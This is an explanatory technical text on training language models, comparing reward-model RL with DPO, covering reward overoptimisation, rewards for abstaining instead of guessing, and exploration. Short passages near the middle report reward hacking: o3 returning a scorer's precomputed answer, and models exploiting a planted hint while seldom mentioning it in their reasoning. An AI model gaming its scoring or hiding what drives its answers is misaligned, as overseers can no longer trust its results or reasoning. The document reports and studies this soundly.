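β log(π / π_ref) is the model's implicit reward. In the earlier example with three answers, A and B earned 1 and C earned 0. With β = 0.5, the best policy raised A's probability from 0.2 to 0.27 and lowered C's from 0.3 to 0.055. The implicit rewards are then about 0.15 for A and −0.85 for C. They differ by 1, as the true rewards do. Only these differences matter for choosing between answers, and they can be recovered by comparing the policy's probabilities with the reference policy's.

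The gradient weights each pair by how badly the implicit rewards order it. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so the weight is 0.5 before multiplying by β. The weight drops to 0.12 if the model ranks the pair correctly by 2 points, and rises to 0.88 if it ranks the pair incorrectly by 2 points. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting. With it, DPO matched or beat PPO on summaries, dialogue and controlling sentiment, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

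DPO is much simpler than the three-stage procedure, since it needs no sampling during training and no separate reward model. But training through a reward model usually produced better models than DPO and similar methods in the academic, industrial and open-source comparisons cited in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025). The paper also gives a general argument against expecting this advantage. A reward model is a function of the comparisons it was fitted to, so by the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, it cannot hold more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do. The policy's new samples add none either, because the reward model labels them and no person does. Training through a reward model can therefore lose information about those preferences but cannot add any.

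Swamy and colleagues note that the argument from robotics about recovering from mistakes does not obviously resolve this, because a language model cannot delete what it has written.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the two routes reach exactly the same policy. The simplest version leaves out the reference model and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, meaning for keeping the policy's choices varied. Suppose that the available reward models are exactly the functions one gets by taking a policy and adding up its log-probabilities over a response. The proof then takes three steps:

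1. Fitting a reward model and fitting a policy directly now minimise the same loss over the same set of functions. They find the same function, so the reward model r equals log π for the directly fitted policy π.
2. The policy that maximises expected reward plus entropy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r).
3. Since r = log π, exp(r) is π. RL returns the policy that direct fitting had already found.

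The result does not depend on how many comparisons there are or how well they cover the possible responses. It requires that reward models and policies can express the same functions and that both optimisations reach their optimum, which the proof assumes is unique. The version with a reference model, in which direct fitting is DPO, also requires that the network can represent the policies that would fit the comparisons best out of all conceivable policies.

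Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compared RL using a reward model with DPO, assuming unlimited data but networks with limited capacity. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network cannot represent the best policy, RL is at least as good as DPO and sometimes strictly better. RL then selects the highest-value policy that the network can represent, whereas DPO selects the one that best predicts the comparisons, and these may differ. If the policy network can represent the best policy but the reward model cannot represent the true reward, DPO is at least as good, because it avoids the faulty reward. Such mismatches occur in practice. For example, OpenAI's InstructGPT project used a reward model of 6 billion parameters to train a policy of 175 billion. When both networks have the same limitations, the two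 methods again give equal results.

None of these cases explains why the reward model would have an advantage when both networks are the same size and start from the same weights, as in Swamy and colleagues' experiments.

### The same data and the same optimiser

The experiments used the Reddit posts and Pythia, a family of openly available models, in sizes of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model was first trained by SFT on about 117,000 posts with their summaries. Offline DPO then trained the policy directly on about 93,000 human comparisons. Online DPO instead used those comparisons to train a reward model, which started from the same SFT model and differed from the policy only in its last layer. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new pair for DPO.

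Earlier studies had compared DPO with PPO, so a difference could have come from the optimiser. This experiment used DPO for both routes, with the same settings and number of updates, and changed only the training pairs. It therefore did not test a policy gradient. It used the reward model's scores only to choose the best and worst of 25 samples, which it drew once before the update instead of continually. The experiment isolates one part of the RL recipe, training on the model's own responses ranked by a learned score.

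The judge, GPT-4o, compared summaries of 600 held-out posts, and the researchers repeated each training run with three random seeds. When training started from the SFT model, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline DPO's. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons.

Another result is harder to reconcile with the argument about information. A round of online DPO further improved a model that had already trained with offline DPO, although the reward model had learned from the same comparisons as the policy. A second pass of offline DPO over the human comparisons did not give the same improvement. The gain also appeared when Swamy and colleagues left GPT-4o out and measured the objective itself, which combines how well the policy fits the preference data with how close it stays to the reference model. This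 suggests that the online models were not merely exploiting GPT-4o's preferences.

### Explanations that do not fit

Swamy and colleagues object to the common view that feedback on a model's own samples is more useful to it, because the view lacks a mechanism. The labels on those samples come from the old comparisons, and in principle one could compute the best policy for a given reward model without sampling from the current policy.

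Earlier theoretical work attributed the gap to the KL penalty. DPO controls the distance from the reference model only on the responses in its dataset, so the policy may drift from it on other responses. This probably contributes, but other researchers added an explicit penalty to DPO and closed only part of the gap. In the Pythia experiments, both routes used the same form of regularisation, but the gap remained.

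Extra samples might also help for computational reasons, even if they contain no new information. A sudoku with more squares filled in is easier to solve, although the original clues already determined the answer. To test this, the researchers had the policy write summaries for the posts in the SFT dataset as well. This nearly tripled the number of pairs but hardly changed the win rate.

Perhaps reward models make better use of varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many models, so to test this, the researchers built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners. On this dataset, online DPO from the SFT model did only about as well as offline DPO, which is unsurprising because it essentially replaced GPT-4o's labels on such summaries with a reward model's imitation of them. But a round of online DPO still improved a model already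 trained with offline DPO, which the hypothesis does not predict.

The remaining candidate explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses than implicit rewards do, and the measurements agreed with this. On held-out human comparisons, a separate reward model predicted people's choices best, a policy's summed log-probabilities did worse, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The order was the same when each scorer picked the best of many new summaries. Swamy and colleagues think this restates the puzzle without explaining it, because the scorers learned from the same data with nearly the same network, and the difference was already present on familiar kinds of summary.

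### A simple scorer narrows the search

Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to do it from fewer examples. Computer scientists call this difference a generation–verification gap. The paper illustrates it with a maze, where checking that a route reaches the goal without passing through a wall is easier than knowing which way to turn at every square.

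When a policy writes a summary, the probability it gives each token must reflect all the ways the summary could continue and how good each would be. A reward model reads the finished summary, so it doesn't have to account for possible continuations. DPO expresses its implicit reward through token probabilities, so it must learn the policy's harder function even though its loss looks like a reward model's.

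On this account, the two-stage route chooses among fewer policies. Suppose a network can represent 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different policies, but there are only 2⁵⁰ simple scorers, each with one best policy. Direct fitting chooses among all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, while fitting a simple scorer and then finding its best policy chooses among at most 2⁵⁰. In statistical bounds like the one by Foster and colleagues, the data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so the two-stage route would need about a twentieth as much. The reward model reduces the data needed by excluding policies that no simple scorer would rank highest, not by adding information.

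Swamy and colleagues prove that if RL finds the exact best policy for the chosen scorer, the two stages together are equivalent to fitting the comparisons directly, with the choice restricted to policies that are best for some simple scorer. The explanation also requires that training favour simple scorers, because a large network can represent complicated ones too. They cite several theories of why neural networks tend to learn simple functions first but do not choose between them. In the 2026 conference version, they state explicitly that the advantage is needing less data.

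Shi and colleagues prove that such an advantage can exist. In their example, a response has d measurable features, of which only k affect the true reward. With n comparisons, a reward model limited in how many features it can use has an error that shrinks roughly like k log(d) / n. The error of DPO is at least of order d / n, because translating the reward into token probabilities spreads the few relevant features over many parameters. With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, and ignoring constants, k log(d) / n is about 29 times smaller than d / n. The example is artificial, and ordinary training limits the number of features a reward model uses only loosely, if at all.

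### Removing the advantage

If the explanation is right, online DPO should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues first checked that judging is easier than writing for ordinary summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as ones of the same size, and much larger ones did no better.

The next experiment made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries. With so few tokens, a model can practically score every possible summary and convert the scores into probabilities, so it has little to plan. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, chose the winners and judged the results on 6,000 posts. Adding a round of online DPO to offline DPO now raised the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point.

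The other test made judging harder by replacing human preference with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words of the reference summary appear in the output in the same order. To compute this from the post alone, a scorer would have to produce the reference summary itself, so scoring would be no easier than writing. Online DPO gave no improvement, but a second pass of offline DPO gave a small one, so the models could still improve.

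The explanation made predictions that could have failed, but both tests changed more than the relative difficulty of judging. Two-word summaries leave less room for one model to be better than another. For ROUGE-L, the reward model may simply have been inaccurate, in which case it would not help on any theory. The constant gap across dataset sizes is also weak evidence. The explanation predicts that the gap disappears with enough data, so Swamy and colleagues have to assume that 93,000 comparisons are far from enough. They cautiously describe their explanation as the hypothesis against which they found the least evidence.

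### Learning to rank without learning to write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that implicit rewards are often less accurate than separate reward models, but dispute that this is because the model must learn to write. They prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct response above every wrong one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.5, that factor is about 7.4. If the starting model writes a correct response once in a billion attempts, the trained model can rank every pair of correct and wrong responses correctly and still write a correct one fewer than eight times in a billion.

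The researchers tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no fast general method for finding one is known. After Pythia-1B was trained on pairs of correct and wrong routes, its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the 98.0% of a separate reward model. The same model never produced a correct route when asked to write one.

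Their alternative explanation is that, because of the softmax, raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of the others at that position, including tokens that mean the same thing. Training a model to prefer "Yes" to "No" may therefore lower its implicit reward for "Sure". A separate reward model scores a response using the network's internal representation of the whole response, in which "Yes" and "Sure" are likely to be close together.

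In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of scorer to prefer four replies that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both were always right on the original replies. On paraphrases, the separate reward models still were, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, which means they had learned the reverse preference for the new wording. With ordinary chat data, separate reward models were again more robust to paraphrase and translation, although implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

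This weakens the claim that implicit rewards are inaccurate because writing is hard. It also suggests another way to interpret the ROUGE-L test, since a score based on exact words should suit a scorer that is sensitive to exact words. It explains the two-word result less easily, and a simple scorer may still help to find a good writer. The model in the Hamiltonian test had learned to judge routes without learning to write them, so some further step would have to turn its judgement into good responses. Sampling and scoring could not do that for a model that never writes a correct route.

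There is good evidence that, for short summaries by models of up to 7 billion parameters, a reward model learns more from a set of comparisons than DPO does. The evidence suggests, but does not establish, that this is because judging is simpler than writing. Softmax competition between tokens may also explain part of the difference.

### Pushing a learned score too far

A reward model is accurate only for responses somewhat like those it was trained on, and RL changes the responses. Stiennon and colleagues tested how this affects summary quality by training a series of policies against an early reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asking people to judge the results. With light optimisation, people liked the summaries better than before. With heavier optimisation, the reward model's scores kept rising while people's ratings fell, and eventually higher scores went with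 worse summaries. The most heavily optimised summaries were barely grammatical and repeated the same stock phrases from one post to the next.

The formula for the best policy shows how a rare error can produce such a curve. Suppose a model writes an ordinary summary 80% of the time, a good one 19.99% and a garbled one 0.01%. The reward model correctly gives 0 to ordinary summaries and 1 to good ones, but mistakenly gives 2 to garbled ones. As the penalty β weakens, the best policy changes as follows.

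| Strength of penalty (β) | Ordinary | Good | Garbled | Average score from the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 80% | 20% | 0.01% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.05% | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 65% | 0.2% | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 91% | 7% | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 8% | 92% | 1.92 |

The reward model's score rises with every row of the table, but the share of good summaries falls sharply between the last two. Stiennon and colleagues could not find this turning point from the score alone, so they needed fresh human judgements. Testing the reward model on the starting model's own summaries would not help much, because the error shows up in only one in 10,000 of them.

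Imitation fails differently from RL because SFT trains a model to match the distribution of its demonstrations. If one demonstration in 10,000 is garbled, a well-fitted model writes garbled text about that often. Common faults also persist at about the rate at which they occur in the data. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to be able to describe the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject. RL can remove a common fault that the scorer penalises, but it can also multiply a rare one that the scorer rewards.

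Better reward models delay the decline but are unlikely to prevent it, partly because there may be no correct score to learn. Swamy and colleagues note that the Bradley–Terry model is not a reasonable assumption when data come from many raters. If a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce its choices. Where a fixed check is available, developers can also use it instead of a learned score, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero.

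Fixed checks also have loopholes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring procedure in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one attempt, when asked to write a faster program, o3 wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scorer had already computed. On a broader set of software tasks, METR found such behaviour in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. It suggested that the rate was higher on the research tasks because the model could see the whole scoring function.

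In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic studied models during training rather than after it. They built RL environments that hinted at a wrong answer in the prompt and rewarded the model for giving it. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

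## Questions the model cannot answer: how imitation can teach guessing

A model summarizing a post can take all its facts from the post, but a model asked who founded a company must rely on what it learned in pre-training if it cannot search for the answer. The people who write demonstrations do not know which facts the model retained. In a 2023 talk, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that this makes imitation a source of hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. Goldberg (2023) explained the argument at greater length that April.

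The news site The Decoder reported two examples from the talk. In the first, a demonstration pairs a question about the genre of Star Wars with the answer "Sci-Fi". A model that has this fact from pre-training learns to answer questions from what it has stored. In the second, a demonstration pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer "Solo", but the fact was not in the pre-training data. The model may memorise this answer, which does little harm and is of little use. If it learns something more general, it learns to make up a plausible name when it does not have the fact, even though the demonstration is correct.

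Imitation can also teach the opposite mistake, since a demonstration of "I don't know" trains the model to withhold an answer it may have. Copying a stronger model's outputs leads to both guessing and withholding, because the two models have learned different facts.

With RL, the trainer only needs to know whether an answer is right. Invented answers are usually wrong and answers from stored facts are usually right, so over many questions the model is rewarded for relying on stored facts. Schulman argues that demonstrations can teach a model how to express uncertainty, but that it needs RL to learn when to do so. Goldberg uses "RL" for any method that scores the model's own answers, so the argument doesn't favour policy gradients in particular.

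### Two weaker arguments

Goldberg separates this from two other arguments for RL. One is that a good answer can be worded in many ways, and SFT penalises all but the demonstrated one. Goldberg finds this argument intuitive but unconvincing, since supervised learning works well in practice.

The other argument is that demonstrations give only positive feedback, while a score can also mark an answer as wrong. This difference is large in learning theory. If a teacher with a rule in mind shows the numbers 4, 8 and 16, the rule could be "powers of two" or "multiples of four", and a careless teacher may never show a number that separates the two. A learner who can ask whether 12 fits can tell which of the two it is, as long as the teacher answers truthfully. SFT doesn't supply this kind of feedback, because it lowers the probability of correct and incorrect alternatives alike. Goldberg accepts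 this as part of the case for RL, but how much it matters depends on how badly the demonstrators choose their examples. The argument about unknown facts applies even when every demonstration is correct and well chosen.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning on unknown facts affects PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model. They sampled 170 answers to each of a set of short factual questions from the base model, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

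The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all. When half the facts in the dataset were unknown, accuracy on the test questions fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes. When all of them were unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. On the questions that the base model had answered most reliably, the accuracy of the model trained only on unknown facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

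A simple linear formula described most of the variation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / dataset size) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / dataset size)

Learning an unknown fact therefore hurt performance about as much as learning a known fact helped it. It also hurt performance on kinds of question absent from the fine-tuning data, though the effect was smaller, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3.

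These results fit Schulman's argument but do not test it directly. The argument implies that a model will guess where it lacks a fact, whereas the most striking losses were on facts the model had before. New facts may have partly overwritten old ones. Long training alone does not explain the losses, because 50 passes over the best-known facts lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, and only on short answers.

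Later work supports both interpretations. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two findings. Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions the way such questions were answered in their training data, which is close to what Schulman predicted. Sun and colleagues found that names a model had newly learned as answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts, which looks more like interference between facts.

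If models copy the way demonstrations handle unfamiliar questions, the demonstrated answer to those questions could be "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the dataset in which half the facts were unknown to the model. At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong ones from 57% to about 22%. Further training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions it answered. This method is still imitation, but it requires first scoring the model's own answers to find out which facts it can already recall.

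### A right-or-wrong score also rewards guessing

Goldberg expected RL to discourage invented answers because they would score badly in the long run. That holds only if a wrong answer scores worse than no answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and abstaining has none. Their point is about tests, but a training reward that scores answers this way equally favors guessing.

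A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is

p − c(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than c / (1 + c).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Answering pays when the chance of being right is above | Expected reward for answering with a 60% chance |
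|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining unless the answer is certain to be wrong. Training does not require the model to report p or the trainer to know it. If the model gets 60% of one kind of question right, answering such questions earns 0.6 − 0.4c on average, and training raises or lowers the probability of answering accordingly. But the model needs some internal signal that separates these questions from those it answers more reliably.

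The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), o4-mini got 24% of the questions on SimpleQA, a factual test, right and 75% wrong. A newer OpenAI model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The older model has higher accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it scores −51 points per 100 questions and the newer one scores −4. A model that always abstained would score 0.

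Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt has not been enough to stop models from guessing. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models about penalties of up to 100 points, but the models still typically abstained on less than 1% of questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, found that four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the penalty rose. But all four still scored below zero on SimpleQA at penalties of 3 and 9.

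### Training with a reward for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) put the penalty into the training reward. The researchers used GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and compared this with a right-or-wrong reward and two kinds of imitation. In ordinary SFT, the model copied the correct answers. In R-Tuning, the researchers sampled 256 answers to each question and replaced the target with "I don't know" if all of them were wrong. The table gives averages over four sets of questions for Llama 3.1 8B without a search tool.

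| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RL, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| RL, +1 / 0 / −1 reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Schulman was right about ordinary SFT here, since it eliminated abstention and made the model less accurate. Kalai and colleagues' objection also held, because RL with a right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention too. The models trained with R-Tuning and with the three-way reward abstained about equally often, but the three-way reward model gave far more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. It had learned better when to abstain, which is the part of the task Schulman assigned to RL. R-Tuning fixes its labels before training, whereas RL keeps scoring the model as it changes.

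Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. In a test with retrieved documents, models trained with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions. The researchers judged 0 the best, but they measured performance as correct answers minus wrong ones, which is the same scoring rule as the reward that gives 0 for abstaining.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found a larger drop in correct answers. On a set of questions that people had typed into Google, Llama 3.1 8B answered 56.3% correctly after training with the right-or-wrong reward, but only 34.9% with the three-way reward. They trace this to the way GRPO compares responses. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is about 2.65 for any penalty c, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. Early in training, such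 groups outnumbered those with both an abstention and a correct answer, so the model learned to abstain before it had learned to answer better. In some runs it ended up abstaining on every question, which made all rewards in a group equal and stopped learning.

Their remedy makes the reward for abstaining depend on the group of responses. If at least one response is correct, abstaining is penalised as heavily as a wrong answer. If none is, abstaining earns +1. For part of the data, an early stage of training uses the right-or-wrong reward instead, so that the model improves its answers first. The model then answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% wrongly, against 34.9% and 11.5% with the plain three-way reward. Whether that is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, the new method scores higher, at 26.0 points per 100 questions against 23.4, but with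 a penalty of 3 it scores lower, at −7.4 against 0.4. Because a single lucky answer in the group is enough for abstaining to be penalised, the method encourages answers in which a cautious user would have little confidence.

Mohamadi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that models respond to the size of the penalty. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and errors fell below 2%. With a penalty of 10, it abstained at one point on 97% of the easier puzzles, but the rate was back to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle and did not recover.

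On competition mathematics, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut a larger model's wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstention rose from almost nothing to 34%. Accuracy on the problems it answered rose from 88.6% to 95.8%. Errors therefore fell partly because the model chose which problems to answer, not only because it answered fewer.

### When the model never says "I don't know"

In most of these experiments, the model already abstained occasionally or the prompt invited it to. RL cannot reward a behaviour that the model never samples, and Goldberg had warned that a model might never produce "I don't know". He suggested demonstrating some abstentions first and then using RL.

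*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in Granite 3.3 2B, a small IBM model. Before training, the model abstained on 0.03% of mathematics problems, even though the prompt told it to answer only if certain. After RL with a higher reward for abstaining than for a wrong answer, it abstained on 0%. When SFT came before RL, with "I don't know" as the target for a random 30% of the questions, the model abstained on 39% of problems after RL.

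The demonstrations taught the model to abstain, but it also gave far fewer correct answers. With RL alone, it answered 66% of questions correctly and 34% incorrectly. With SFT first, it answered 35% correctly and 26% incorrectly, so correct answers fell by 31 points and errors by only 8. Choosing the questions at random may be part of the reason, since it trains the model to abstain on questions it can answer. But the results were even worse with only questions that the model had got wrong, at 21.3% correct and 33.7% incorrect. Jha and colleagues think that too many of those demonstrations had "I don't know" as the answer. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the loss of correct answers is too large to be sampling error.

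All these rewards require sorting answers into correct, wrong or abstaining. Schulman noted in the talk that long answers often mix true and false statements, and that a program may have one error in a hundred lines. Human raters may not have the information to spot the error. A reward model trained on their comparisons doesn't reliably measure how much worse a confident error is than an admission of ignorance, and the threshold c / (1 + c) depends on that difference.

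## Teaching a model one sentence by reward alone: the need for exploration

Jha and colleagues rewarded abstention in a model that almost never abstained, and the model did not learn to abstain. Any behaviour that a model rarely produces raises the same difficulty. Clay and colleagues measured it in a very simple setting, where a response either contains an exact line or doesn't. They used RL to teach language models the line from *Forrest Gump* that compares life to a box of chocolates.

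Exploration means producing varied responses so that good ones appear and can be reinforced. A language model explores by sampling from its own probabilities, so what it finds depends on its coverage, the probability it initially gives to good responses. Clay and colleagues changed the coverage of four Qwen models by fine-tuning them before RL. For SFT+, a fifth of the training examples were the target line and the rest were other film quotations, which kept the model from forgetting its other abilities. For SFT−, they reversed the SFT objective to make the line less likely. They also kept an unmodified version of each model.

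The reward was 1 for the exact line, minus up to 0.5 for extra text, and 0 for everything else. This reward is sparse because a response with one wrong word scores the same as an irrelevant one. The table shows the chance of producing the line before and after RL, measured on 10,000 samples.

| Model | SFT+ | Unmodified | SFT− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
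| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0.00% → 0.00% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0.00% → 0.00% |

Every model that started above 3% learned the line, and none that started below 0.5% did. Size did not help, since the largest model never produced the line unless SFT had taught it first. The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 steps and then improved rapidly. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B never improved rapidly. Clay and colleagues describe that run as a complete failure with a flat reward curve. This seems inconsistent with the 10.0% in their final test, but even at 10.0% the model was far from learning the line.

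### How long a model waits for a success

If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 16 samples is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. This is about 43% for p = 3.5% and about 8% for p = 0.5%. At 0.5%, all 16 responses fail in about 92% of groups, and the scores from those groups don't change the model. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a developer would need about 85 samples at 3.5% and about 600 at 0.5%.

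A low starting probability also slows later growth. When only one answer earns a reward, the expected gradient on its logit is p(1 − p), and a small rise in the logit raises the probability by p(1 − p) times that rise. While p is small, it therefore grows at a rate proportional to p², and the time it takes to become large is inversely proportional to its starting value. If that takes 40 steps from 3.52%, it would take about 290 from 0.48%. This estimate is rough, because it treats the line as a single choice and ignores differences between the models, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would reduce the number of steps. But it suggests that a longer run might have been enough for Qwen3-1.7B.

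A longer run is less likely to help the unmodified Qwen3-8B. It never produced the sentence in 10,000 samples, so its chance of doing so was probably below 0.03% per sample and could have been many orders of magnitude lower. SFT doesn't require waiting for the model to produce the sentence, because the developer supplies it, however unlikely it is.

### A competition problem

Clay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. The task is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), so one factor must be zero. The first gives 51 pairs and the second gives 67, but both include x = y = 0, so the answer is 117.

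The SFT+ version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 26.6% of 128 samples before RL and 85.9% after RL with a right-or-wrong reward. The unmodified model went from 3.9% to 10.2%, and the SFT− version stayed at zero. Low coverage was again an obstacle, but the starting probability cannot fully explain the unmodified model's small gain, since Qwen2-7B learned the film line from a slightly lower start. The film line may have been easier to learn because every success reinforces the same words, while correct solutions to a problem can differ in wording and method.

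### Credit for getting closer

A dense reward gives credit for partial progress. For the film line, Clay and colleagues used the edit distance D, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the response into the target. With n as the length of the longer of the two texts, the reward is

reward = max(0, 1 − D / n)

The line has 68 characters. A response that stops after "chocolates" is missing 36 of them and gets a reward of about 0.47. A response with "bag" instead of "box" needs two substitutions and gets about 0.97. Both would get zero under the sparse reward.

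For the competition problem, the researchers wrote five milestones by hand, from setting up the factorisation to subtracting the pair that is counted twice. A language model with 32 billion parameters read each finished solution and judged which milestones it had reached. The milestones were worth 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and a correct final answer earned 1. Later milestones were worth more to keep the model being trained from learning to complete only the easy steps. The researchers call the judge a process reward model, the usual name for a model that scores the steps of a solution as well as its result, though this one gives a single number for the whole response.

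To see why this helps, suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It completes all five in about 3% of responses, so most groups of 16 contain at most one success. But the number of steps completed varies a lot within a group, and the model can learn from those differences straight away. As the early steps become reliable, more responses reach the later ones.

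The table compares the two rewards for models that had no SFT on the target.

| Task and model | Before RL | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film line, Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Film line, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Film line, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |

In Clay and colleagues' experiments, every model that benefited from a dense and accurate reward already succeeded at least three times in a thousand before training, and the models that started at zero stayed there. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that such a reward can teach behaviours with almost no support in the starting model. Partial credit helps only if some samples come closer to the target line than others, and a model that never writes anything like that line may not produce such samples.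 Training and testing also used the same problem, so a model that learned to answer 117 may not have become better at mathematics.

Dense rewards can also hurt performance. On the film line, the SFT+ version of Qwen3-1.7B did worse with the edit-distance reward than with the sparse one, probably because a near miss already earns almost the full reward. Something similar may have happened on the competition problem. The SFT− model never gave the right answer under the dense reward, but its average reward rose to about 0.6. That is the total reward for all five milestones, and also the reward for answering 118, which is the result of ignoring the overlap between the two families of solutions.

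### Copying some demonstrations first

One remedy is to train by imitation first, as the SFT+ results show. Imitation raised Qwen3-8B from 0% to 42.8%, which gave RL some successes to reinforce, and RL then raised it to 100%.

A warm start can also do harm. Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *ExpRL*, collected hard mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 64 attempts each and fine-tuned the model on human-written solutions to them. Its accuracy on a different set of problems, AIME 2026, fell from 51% to 6%. A further stage of RL with a right-or-wrong reward raised it only to 30%, while a model trained with that reward in both stages reached 59%. The human solutions were very different from the model's own reasoning, and copying them seems to have disrupted a method that already worked about half the time. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, had no existing method of producing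 the film line for SFT to disrupt, and it was tested only on the line it had copied.

### Adding easier problems

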